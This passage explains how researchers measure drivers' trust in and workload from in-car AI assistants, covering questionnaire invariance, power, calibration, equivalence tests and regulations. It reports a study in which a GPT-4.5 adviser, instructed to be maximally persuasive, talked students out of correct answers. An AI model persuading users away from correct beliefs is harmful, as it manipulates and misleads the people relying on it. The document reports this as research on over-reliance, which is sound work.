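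Studies of assistants have also begun to compare cultures. Hardin says that preferences for in-vehicle agents differ strongly between cultures. He cites a 2025 study of Chinese and German users by Sogemeier and colleagues, which concluded that a voice assistant's performance and appearance both affect the user's experience. He also cites a 2025 study by Lan and colleagues on cultural differences in how vehicle agents should repair their failures. Zhang and Kyong Lee (2025) studied the same problem with robots, using three kinds of failure and four repair strategies, such as the robot taking the blame.

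Comparing repair strategies within each country removes some of the effect of rating habits. Suppose trust after a wrong turning is rated 3.0 without an apology and 4.0 with one in country A, and 3.5 and 4.5 in country B. The apology raises trust by one point in both countries, whether or not people in B tend to tick higher numbers. But the comparison doesn't help if people in one country avoid the ends of the scale, because that also shrinks the differences. If people in B use half as much of the scale, an apology may seem half as effective there even if it works equally well.

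### Does the questionnaire mean the same thing to both groups?

Researchers can test for some of these problems with measurement invariance, a set of checks on whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups. The usual model for a person's answer to question $j$ is

$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j T + e_j$$

Here $T$ is the person's trust and $e_j$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit, and the intercept $\tau_j$ is the expected answer when $T$ is zero. Researchers then proceed in steps:

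1. They check that the same questions belong together in both groups (configural invariance).
2. They force the loadings to be equal in both groups and see whether the model fits much worse. If it doesn't, a one-unit rise in trust changes the answers by the same amount in both (metric invariance).
3. They force the intercepts to be equal too. If the model still fits, people with the same trust give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to (scalar invariance).

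Metric invariance is enough for comparing the effect of an apology in two countries. Comparing average trust requires scalar invariance as well.

A single badly translated statement can greatly distort trust scores. Suppose drivers in two countries trust an assistant equally, but the word for "confident" sounds stronger in one language, so drivers there rate that statement 0.9 points lower. Their average on the three-statement S-TIAS would then be 0.3 points lower, a difference as large as the effect of progress reports in the BMW experiment.

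Trust seems to be particularly hard to translate. *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces* (2024) describes German and Japanese versions of an English questionnaire about how people see a voice assistant as a conversation partner. German is closer to English than Japanese is, so the researchers could compare a similar language with a more distant one. They found subtle biases towards English speakers, notably in the parts on trust and reliance.

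Carmakers have used translated questionnaires without this kind of evidence. In *A Global Questionnaire?* (2022), Löw, Sogemeier and colleagues, all at BMW, reported that earlier research had tested the System Usability Scale in different languages. But they knew of no international study showing that it could be used for the same product in different markets, so they examined this with an infotainment system. Tolbert and Nojoumian tested measurement invariance across their three countries only when they extended an earlier conference paper for a journal.

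Tolbert and Nojoumian used software to translate their survey questions into German and Spanish. A native speaker of each language reviewed the translations, but nobody translated them back into English as a check. The researchers regard the favorable invariance results as partial evidence that the scales work similarly, but acknowledge that the results can't establish that the questions have the same meaning.

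One reason is that the test can't detect a habit that shifts all answers equally, because it only detects questions that are out of line with the others. If people in one country add half a point to every answer, and all the questions have similar loadings, the model estimates their trust as half a point higher.

Another problem is that Panama had only 41 respondents. In a group that small, even a substantial difference in one question may not make the model fit noticeably worse. Tolbert and Nojoumian also adjusted their models after seeing where the models fitted the data badly, so a good fit is weaker evidence until someone repeats it with new respondents. Researchers who use a single trust question can't run the test, because they have no other questions to compare it with.

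Respondents in Panama differed from those in Germany and the United States in how much they trusted AI to handle driving, and the difference largely remained after adjusting for demographics. However, most Panamanian respondents came through local contacts, while the Germans and Americans came mainly through an online survey platform, and invariance testing can't correct for that difference.

### Parked, moving and simulated cars

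The same person can also give different ratings in different driving situations. Sasalovici and colleagues gave 24 front-seat passengers the same tasks and questionnaires in a parked car and in the same car moving at up to 30 km/h. The passengers selected targets through a headset and had no assistant. Their average raw NASA-TLX workload score was 42.5 in the parked car and 47.1 in the moving car.

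This rise almost certainly reflects a real change. Performance ratings worsened by 10.7 points, which accounts for about 40% of the increase in the overall score. Passengers' actual performance also worsened, with their average error rate across the four selection methods rising from about 16% to 25%. Mental demand and frustration each rose by about 5 points, while effort and time pressure did not change significantly.

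Motion also changed which method seemed easiest.

| Average workload (0 to 100) | Parked | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Touching the target | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| Pointing with the hand | 42.1 | 42.2 |
| Looking at the target and pinching | 39.3 | 47.9 |
| Pointing with the head | 40.7 | 50.3 |

Pointing with the head had the second-lowest workload in the parked car but the highest in the moving one. A team that tested only in a parked car would have chosen looking and pinching, one of the two methods that worsened most when the car was moving.

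Speech may be less sensitive to motion. Sasalovici and colleagues cite an experiment on a moving platform in which motion impaired selection by gaze and gesture but left touch and speech largely unaffected. In a real car, however, road noise and other people's conversations can cause speech recognition errors that don't occur in a quiet laboratory.

Trust fell from 4.35 to 3.98 out of 5 when the car moved, and understanding fell from 4.15 to 3.65. These changes are harder to interpret because the questions, taken from Körber's questionnaire, were meant to cover trust in an automated vehicle, but a human drove the car. Passengers in a parked car can also easily agree that "The system state was always clear to me", because the car isn't doing anything. They may have understood the questions differently once the car moved, rather than lost trust. Researchers can test measurement invariance between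 situations as well as between countries, but 24 people are far too few.

Perceived safety also fell, from 1.91 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3, although the car moved slowly through a traffic-calmed area. Participants in a simulator face even less danger, so their trust ratings should be a worse guide than their workload ratings to what would happen on the road.

Some direct evidence suggests that simulators preserve the order of tasks by workload. In the 2013 study by Strayer's team, workload ratings rose from the easier tasks to the harder ones in the laboratory, the simulator and the real car. That supports using a simulator to find out which of two tasks is harder, but it doesn't show that a score of 40 in a simulator predicts a score of 40 on the road. Performance measures also differ in how well they transfer. Sasalovici and colleagues describe a comparison by Ng and Brewster in which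 people using a touchscreen were about as accurate in a real vehicle as in a simple simulator, but slower.

Simulators vary widely, so a study can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. Their motion can range from none to that of a real vehicle, and their view from a flat screen to the real world. Sasalovici and colleagues note that most studies of how people control in-car systems used simple simulators without motion. In their own experiment, passengers had a real view and real motion but didn't have to drive.

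Events on the road affect ratings as much as the setting does. In the virtual-reality study, passengers' trust in the agent's decisions averaged 5.18 for important events and 4.72 for less important ones. When the same passengers rated the agent that always spoke, their trust ranged from 4.29 for a mild slowdown to 5.88 for an emergency vehicle. This gap of 1.6 points is about five times the effect of progress reports in the BMW experiment. A team could therefore raise an assistant's average trust rating considerably by testing it mainly in emergencies.

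### First drives, second drives and the moment of asking

Drivers who try two versions of an assistant may rate the second differently because they have learned how to phrase requests or have become bored. Researchers usually have half the participants start with each version. If everyone then adds half a point to whichever version they try second, both versions' averages rise equally and the difference between them stays the same.

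The extra half point still makes individual differences more spread out. If their standard deviation would otherwise be 1 point, it becomes

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$$

and the study needs about 25% more people to detect the same effect, unless the analysis takes order into account. Varying the order also fails to help when one sequence has a special effect. A driver who starts with an assistant that makes mistakes may remain suspicious of a good one, whereas a driver who starts with the good one has no such reason for suspicion.

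Hamid and colleagues found no significant order effects, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. Twenty passengers started with the selective agent and 21 with the talkative one, so the study could reliably detect only an order effect of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly 1.3 points for trust.

Trust also changes over longer periods, as it did for the drivers who used adaptive cruise control for two months. Tolbert and Nojoumian cite research by Hartwich and colleagues in which people's first experience with a self-driving car greatly affected their trust. They also cite a virtual reality experiment by Shahrdar and colleagues in which passengers regained trust after faulty driving once they had spent enough time with a car that drove defensively. A rating taken just after a mistake may therefore be accurate for that moment but a poor guide to trust the following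 week.

In studies that last for weeks, the average rating can rise without anyone changing their mind, because drivers who dislike the assistant may stop using it and drop out. Researchers should therefore report the early ratings of those who left.

Ratings also depend on when passengers are asked, even within a single ride. Hamid and colleagues asked passengers how appropriate the agent's communication was after each of six events and again after each set of rides. Averaged over the events, the selective agent scored 0.59 points higher, a significant difference (p = 0.019). At the end of the rides, it scored 0.46 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.188).

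The average differences are similar, but the end-of-ride ratings are much less precise. The confidence intervals imply that individual differences had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for the averaged ratings and 2.2 for the end-of-ride ratings. Averaging six answers reduces noise, while a single answer at the end may depend heavily on whichever event the passenger remembers.

Final ratings are not always worse, though. For interruption, the selective agent's advantage was 1.57 points in the averaged ratings and 1.96 in a final question about disruption, and the final ratings varied less between people. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the questions. Repeated interruptions may also be more annoying than the ratings of each one suggest, in which case the final rating captures an effect that the average misses. Researchers need ratings straight after a particular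 message to improve it, and a final rating as well to find out whether people would keep the assistant switched on.

### How many ratings, and how many people?

The benefit of repeated ratings is easy to calculate. The formula for Cronbach's alpha also works with drives in place of questions, and is then called the Spearman-Brown formula. If one rating has a consistency of 0.6, the average of four drives has a consistency of

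$$\frac{4 \times 0.6}{1 + 3 \times 0.6} = \frac{2.4}{2.8} \approx 0.86$$

Averaging ratings over two drives would give a consistency of 0.75, and averaging over eight would give 0.92, so the first few repetitions help most. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that the driver's trust isn't changing. If trust climbs from 3 to 5 over four drives, an average of 4 describes neither the first drive nor the last well. High consistency also doesn't rule out the influence of rating habits, because a person's habits are consistent too.

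More participants make the average for the whole group more precise. For a study in which everyone tries both versions, the number needed for an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 0.05 threshold is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d_z^2} + 2$$

where 1.96 comes from the threshold, 0.84 comes from the 80%, and the 2 is a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation. An effect of 0.38 requires about 56 people:

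$$\frac{7.85}{0.38^2} + 2 \approx 56$$

An effect of 0.26 requires about 118. Because the effect size is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people.

The BMW experiment had 45 participants, and the effect sizes calculated from its published t-values were 0.31 for trust and 0.33 for workload. Detecting effects of those sizes reliably would require about 84 people for trust and 74 for workload. If the true effect on trust is 0.31, a study with 45 people has only about an even chance of finding it. A repetition with the same number of people could therefore easily find no significant effect, which would be only weak evidence against the original result.

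Low power also makes published effects look too large. A study with a 50% chance of detecting a real effect tends to reach significance when random variation has inflated its estimate. A team planning a follow-up should therefore recruit more people than the published effect size suggests.

The passenger study shows how repeated ratings can reduce the number of people needed. For appropriateness, the averaged ratings had an effect size of 0.38 and the final ratings 0.21. If those were the true values, a researcher would need about 56 people with the averaged ratings but about 180 with only the final rating. However, the ride had to pause for a questionnaire after each event, which is possible in a virtual car but not in a real one on a motorway. Being asked about trust a dozen times may also make people think about it more than they normally would.

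### Remedies and their costs

Anchoring tasks deal with habit. The calculation that Strayer's team used to place tasks between driving alone and the memory task OSPAN also works for one person's ratings. Suppose one driver rates the workload of driving alone at 20, the assistant at 50 and OSPAN at 80, while another gives 5, 20 and 35. Their ratings of the assistant look very different, but the relative positions are

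$$\frac{50 - 20}{80 - 20} = \frac{20 - 5}{35 - 5} = 0.5$$

so both drivers place the assistant halfway between the two anchors.

Comparing a driver's rating of the assistant with ratings of two anchor tasks lengthens the session. OSPAN, one of the anchors, took five or six minutes in the Gemini Live study. The result also combines the noise in three ratings instead of one, and it becomes erratic if a driver rates the two anchors almost equally. Each anchor must be equally demanding for everyone. If older drivers find OSPAN harder than younger drivers do, the assistant will look easier for them than it is. For trust, researchers could ask everyone to rate short descriptions of a good assistant and a bad one, such as the phone-plan stories, but that would lengthen the session too.

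Statistical models can separate people from situations when each person gives ratings in several situations. A mixed model treats the rating of person $p$ in situation $s$ as

$$y_{ps} = \mu + a_p + b_s + c_{ps} + e_{ps}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is how far the person's ratings are generally above or below it, and $b_s$ is the same for the situation. The term $c_{ps}$ is the person's particular reaction to that situation, such as a nervous passenger's dislike of silence near a pedestrian, and $e_{ps}$ is noise.

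Sasalovici and colleagues used a model of this type, with a separate baseline for each passenger, to estimate how road surfaces and curves affected the speed and accuracy of selections. Each passenger made hundreds of selections but rated trust and workload only once per drive, after a mix of smooth sections, potholes and curves, so the same analysis wasn't possible for those ratings. To separate $c_{ps}$ from noise, researchers would need at least two ratings from the same person in the same kind of situation. Even then, they couldn't use a model of this kind to tell whether a high $a_p$ comes from real trust or from a habit of ticking high numbers.

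Measuring prior trust takes only a few questions before the ride, and adjusting for it can reduce the number of participants a study needs. Among the virtual-reality passengers, prior trust had a correlation of 0.72 with people's reactions, which means it accounted for about half the variation in them. If the same were true in another study, the adjustment would roughly halve the number of people needed. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting an average change of 0.3 points would require almost 200 people without the adjustment and just under 100 with it. But a correlation of 0.72 is unusually high, and if it were 0.3, the adjustment would reduce the number by only 9%.

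## What counts as a good score?

Higher trust and lower workload aren't always better. A driver who believes everything a poor assistant says will give it a high trust score, and a driver who is nearly asleep on an empty motorway may report very little workload. Hardin asks what low trust means in practice for a system's safety. To answer that, researchers need to know how well the system performs and what people do because they trust or distrust it.

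### Trust that fits the assistant

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea of calibrated trust, which rises and falls with a system's performance, to research on industrial automation. The paper describes trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so the cause of trust matters as well as the amount. A driver who trusts a good assistant only because it has a pleasant voice has about the right amount of trust, but will trust it just as much if a software update makes it worse.

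Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, or giving it a task it shouldn't handle. Under-reliance means rejecting or not using its help when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behaviour. Under-reliance is too, so a trust questionnaire can't measure either directly.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 requests and gets 70 right. Driver A accepts every answer. Driver B accepts 65 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Driver C knows the assistant is right 70% of the time and accepts 70 answers at random.

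| | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 | 65 | 49 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 30 | 5 | 21 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 5 | 21 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 25 | 9 |
| Good decisions | 70 | 90 | 58 |

Driver A may well report the most trust, but makes 20 fewer good decisions than driver B. Driver A does better overall only if rejecting a right answer is more than five times as bad as accepting a wrong one. That is unlikely for a charging stop, where accepting a wrong answer could leave the car stranded and rejecting a right one only means searching again. For a choice of song, neither mistake matters much, and driver A saves the effort of checking.

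Driver C's acceptance rate looks calibrated because it exactly matches the share of answers the assistant gets right, but driver C still does worse than driver A. This is because people who can't tell right answers from wrong ones do best by accepting everything from an assistant that is usually right. Researchers therefore need to record which answers people accept as well as how many.

The example also leaves out errors of omission. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes following a wrong recommendation from missing an event because the system didn't flag it. A driver may stop checking the battery because the assistant usually mentions when it's low, then run out of charge when the assistant doesn't, without ever accepting a wrong answer.

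The right amount of trust in the same assistant can also vary with the question. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), a language model answered people's questions about videos of automated driving. Its answers about the driving scene were 95% accurate, because the researchers had given it a description of the scene. On more general questions, accuracy averaged 61% in one condition and 48% in another.

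### Wrong explanations from a car that drives well

A common way to test calibration is to vary how well a system performs and see whether people's trust or reliance changes with it. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, did this with the explanations an automated car gave. In their study, 232 people in the United States (average age 24) watched online videos of the car handling situations such as a pedestrian in the road or a flat tyre. Each participant saw nine situations in three versions, which differed only in the car's spoken and written explanation.

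When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason (a cyclist), and a third also gave the wrong action (merging right). After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it or take control in that situation.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
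|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were significant. Satisfaction fell, as one would hope when the explanations were worse. Confidence also fell, which surprised the researchers because the driving was identical.

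That fall may be justified, though. A car that announces a merge while it is braking may have a fault in the system that plans its manoeuvres, and a cautious passenger would take that seriously. But if the explanation comes from a separate assistant that only observes the driving, as Hardin describes, its errors are weak evidence of how well the car drives. Passengers can't tell which is the case unless they know how the two systems are connected.

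Participants' confidence in the driving also depended on how serious an error would have been. It was another 0.45 points lower when the announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. This is a sensible reaction if the announcement reflects the car's plans.

Even with accurate explanations, only 37% of participants would have relied on a car that drove correctly in every video. This could be under-reliance, but a clip of 10 to 30 seconds is little evidence that a car can be trusted. The choice was also hypothetical. Participants saw all three versions of each situation, which probably made the errors easier to notice than they would be in a real car.

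### A rise in trust without any errors

The 45 drivers in Kim and Park's study reported more trust in a GPT-4-based system after reading its answers to three road emergencies. Their scores on Körber's questionnaire rose from 50.70 to 59.97, an effect size of 0.75. If the scores are sums of the questionnaire's 19 ratings, the average rating rose from 2.67 to 3.16 on the five-point scale, from just below the midpoint to just above it.

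The paper treats the increase in trust as a success. But every driver saw the same answers, with no worse set for comparison, so the study can't show whether trust would have risen as much after fluent but dangerous advice. Two experts rated how closely the system's answers resembled the drivers' own, giving 4.20 out of 5 for descriptions of the scene and 3.38 for what to do about it. Similarity to drivers' answers is only a rough guide to whether advice is correct, and the study did not measure whether anyone would have followed it.

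Kim and Park also suggest that people with more initial trust gained more, because scores before and after correlated at 0.61. The published figures imply the opposite. With standard deviations of 12.18 before and 15.16 after, each additional point of initial trust predicts only

$$0.61 \times \frac{15.16}{12.18} \approx 0.76$$

additional points of final trust, so people who started higher gained slightly less on average. That tendency is weak enough to be chance in a group of 45.

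### Failures on the road and requests to take over

Trust can fall after a failure and recover before participants fill in a questionnaire. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people make three 15-minute motorway drives in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants rated their trust eight times during each drive, on a scale from 1 to 7. On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive.

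Trust fell immediately after the failure, then recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the failure started and less as soon as it ended. The failure had the same effect on trust whether it came early or late. A single questionnaire at the end of a drive could therefore miss an early failure.

It is hard to say whether trust should have recovered fully. The car was driving well again, but the researchers had not told drivers about its limitations, and a car that has swerved twice for no apparent reason may swerve again. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers would benefit from help recalibrating their trust after a failure.

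Too little reliance can also be dangerous, for instance when a car asks the driver to take over. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, 15 drivers had a robot whose information was always accurate and 15 had one that got one in three pieces of information wrong. Drivers with the accurate robot took over sooner. They also complied with more requests, but only when the robot gave reasons on demand. Drivers ignored only nine of 240 requests, so the difference in compliance is based on very few cases. The slower takeovers are more worrying, because wrong information about the weather or road ahead could delay a driver's response in an emergency.

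High trust has been linked to slow or missing responses as well. In *Under pressure*, a simulated automated car failed either without warning or in an obvious way. Drivers who did not take back control scored higher on Holthausen's situational trust scale than those who did. They may have left the car in control because they trusted it, or reported more trust afterwards because nothing bad had happened.

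*Do you trust me?* cites earlier studies in which drivers with more trust took longer to take over. In its own on-road experiment, drivers rarely intervened when the car swerved around a sudden hazard, and the paper concludes that they trusted the car. But the experiment didn't include a trust questionnaire, and inaction doesn't prove trust, because a driver who is too startled to move looks much the same as one who is calm. A high trust score likewise doesn't prove reliance.

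### Can people tell when an assistant is wrong?

Many errors by an in-car assistant are less obvious than a swerve. A driver sent to a broken charger finds out on arrival, but one sent to a working charger may never learn that a cheaper one was two streets away. Experiments outside vehicles suggest that whether people discover an error matters a great deal.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered science and logic questions, then discussed five of them by text with an adviser based on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

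When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% switched if the adviser had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, even though students with the always-wrong adviser rated it as incorrect more often, at 4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale. A company that looked only at this rating would have overestimated how well people were protecting themselves from bad advice.

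The students felt unsure about those fifth questions. In a later experiment with 420 students, the adviser argued against an answer that the student had got right with great confidence. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of the students who talked to it to give up their correct answer. With feedback, that adviser persuaded 21%, but one that had always been right persuaded 67%. Trust that an assistant has earned can therefore make its next mistake more harmful.

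The adviser had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, unlike an ordinary navigation assistant. When students saw only a one-line recommendation from the AI, 17% switched, compared with 42% after a conversation. Short spoken answers in a car may have less influence than these conversations, although a driver also has less time to question them.

People can also notice errors and still react too little. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of the examples. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new tasks, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. If the tool kept the same success rate, that chance was worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, so they fell by only $0.06 while the value fell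 by $0.20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their skill may have kept even the highest bids low.

A good trust score differs clearly between a good assistant and a bad one, and is associated with accepting an assistant's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Feng likewise considers what people later delegate, monitor and check stronger evidence than favourable ratings. In one study Feng mentions, passengers gave an automated vehicle's agent good ratings while trying to get around its refusal to speed.

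### Why workload has no safe limit

There is no accepted safety limit for the NASA-TLX. Setting one, such as "no more than 50", would need evidence that drivers above that score have more crashes or miss more hazards. In the earlier example, changing only the scoring method moved one driver's score from 35 to 46, so the same drive would meet a limit of 40 under one method and exceed it under the other. A score of 45 also has different consequences in heavy rain than on a clear road, since the driver in the rain may have to react at any moment.

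A very low workload score can also be a problem. On a long, monotonous road, a driver with too little to do can lose concentration or become drowsy, which is known as underload. Monk and colleagues suggest that talking to an assistant might help by raising cognitive load slightly, and cite research on activities that counteract fatigue. An assistant that raised workload from 15 to 25 could make driving safer on an empty motorway but more dangerous at a busy junction.

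Underload is also hard to recognise from a questionnaire. A sleepy driver might report low workload because little is happening, or high workload because staying awake takes effort. Researchers studying underload need to measure alertness as well, for example with reaction times or a sleepiness rating.

### Is a phone call the right benchmark?

There is no fixed limit, so researchers compare an assistant with something familiar, and many choose a hands-free phone call. Both involve listening and speaking while looking mostly at the road. Monk and colleagues cite naturalistic studies, conducted outside the laboratory, that found no rise in crashes during hands-free calls, so they consider an assistant low-risk if it is no more demanding than a call.

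A phone call is a practical benchmark because most drivers know what one is like. Researchers can also include a call in the same session on the same road, so they don't have to compare scores from different studies.

In the Gemini Live study, drivers missed many more signals during calls than when following a map, so an assistant that scores the same as a call still takes a good deal of attention. Calls have a good safety record, but that may not hold for an assistant that speaks unprompted.

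Using Gemini and talking on a hands-free phone also differ in ways a detection task may not measure. For example, a driver may need to check that an assistant has found the right address, which is rarely necessary with a friend on the phone. The test calls were short chats with an experimenter, which may have been easier than an argument with a colleague or a complicated request to an assistant. At the end of the drive, participants rated their agreement that Gemini took the same mental effort as a hands-free call. The median was 3 out of 5 (neutral). Eleven people disagreed, and six of them said that Gemini took more effort.

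Whether a phone call is a fair comparison also depends on what the assistant replaces. If drivers use it instead of typing an address on a screen, typing is the better comparison, and the assistant will probably look much better. If they use it to chat on journeys they would otherwise spend in silence, the better comparison is driving without talking. In that case, even an assistant that is only as demanding as a call adds to the total time drivers spend distracted.

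### "No significant difference" is not "equivalent"

The claim that Gemini Live is about as demanding as a call rests partly on the lack of a significant difference between them. But a real difference can go undetected if the study is too small or its measure is too crude. With only four drivers, almost any two tasks would show no significant difference.

A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which differences fit the data. For single-turn requests, the miss rate was 0.445, compared with 0.431 for calls, a difference of 0.014. The published t-value is 0.47, ignoring its sign, so the standard error is about $0.014/0.47 \approx 0.03$. The 90% confidence interval is then

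$$0.014 \pm 1.645 \times 0.03 \approx -0.035 \text{ to } 0.063$$

This is an approximate calculation made here from rounded figures, and Monk and colleagues did not publish the interval.

At 15 signals a minute, the interval runs from about half a missed signal fewer per minute than during a call to almost one more. Calls raised the miss rate by 0.144 compared with following a map. At the upper end of the interval, single-turn requests would raise it by 44% more than calls did. The data are consistent with an assistant that is slightly easier than a call or noticeably harder.

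To show that two tasks are equivalent, researchers first choose a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter. They then run two tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. At the usual 0.05 threshold, both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

The single-turn result would be inconclusive with a margin of 0.05, because the interval extends to 0.063, but the same data would show equivalence with a margin of 0.07. A team could therefore choose its conclusion by setting the margin after seeing the results. Someone who cares only about safety could drop the lower test, since an assistant that is easier than a call isn't a safety concern, but the upper test would still fail at 0.05.

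No formula gives the right margin. One option is to allow a third of the extra misses that a call causes, or about 0.048. Another is to find out how many missed signals correspond to a meaningful delay in braking. Either way, the team should publish its reasoning before it collects data.

Anthis and colleagues set a margin of $0.05 in advance, based on a pilot study and their view of what would matter in practice. In one comparison, bids differed by only $0.02, but the standard error was also about $0.02, so they could not quite rule out a difference as large as the margin. They reported that the data did not support the hypothesis.

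Proving equivalence usually takes a lot of data. If single-turn requests and calls really had identical miss rates, an 80% chance of showing it with a margin of 0.05 would require a standard error of about

$$\frac{0.05}{1.645 + 1.28} \approx 0.017$$

The standard error in the Gemini Live study was about 0.03. Reducing it to about 0.017 would have taken roughly three times as much data, because standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data.

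Monk and colleagues acknowledge that the detection response task distinguishes very easy tasks from very hard ones better than it distinguishes moderately demanding tasks from each other. If it can't separate the tasks being compared, equivalent miss rates are weak evidence that those tasks impose equivalent cognitive load, and collecting more data wouldn't help.

The same caution applies to trust. Hamid and colleagues found nearly identical average trust scores for their two agents, but the results would not pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 points.

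### What official bodies ask for

NHTSA planned three phases of driver distraction guidelines, the first for built-in screens and controls, the second for phones and other portable devices, and the third for voice systems. In January 2026, Monk and colleagues noted that NHTSA had not yet published the third. The guidelines for built-in systems are voluntary, and their criteria concern where drivers look, not how much effort they report.

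ISO's standard for the detection response task specifies how to run the test but sets no maximum miss rate for a product. ISO 10075-3, a more general standard on mental workload, covers the quality of workload measures, including their consistency and validity. It does not prescribe the NASA-TLX or a maximum score.

European Union law requires new car models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, and the requirement was due to extend to all new cars in July 2026. The system tracks the driver's gaze and, at 50 km/h or more, must warn a driver who looks down for longer than about 3.5 seconds. A driver absorbed in a conversation but facing the road would not set it off.

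Under the EU's rules on drowsiness warnings, carmakers test their systems against drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The car has to warn the driver by level 8. Carmakers use these ratings to check a sensor, not to find out whether drivers like or trust the product.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, gives credit in its 2026 protocols for systems that monitor the driver for distraction and fatigue. It also rewards physical controls for basic functions such as indicators and wipers. Neither criterion is based on how drivers rate an assistant.

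None of these guidelines, standards and rules sets a minimum trust score or a maximum workload score for an in-car assistant, so a high trust rating in a carmaker's advertising doesn't mean the assistant has met an official requirement. If NHTSA does write guidelines for voice systems, limits on glances won't be enough, because they don't cover cognitive load.
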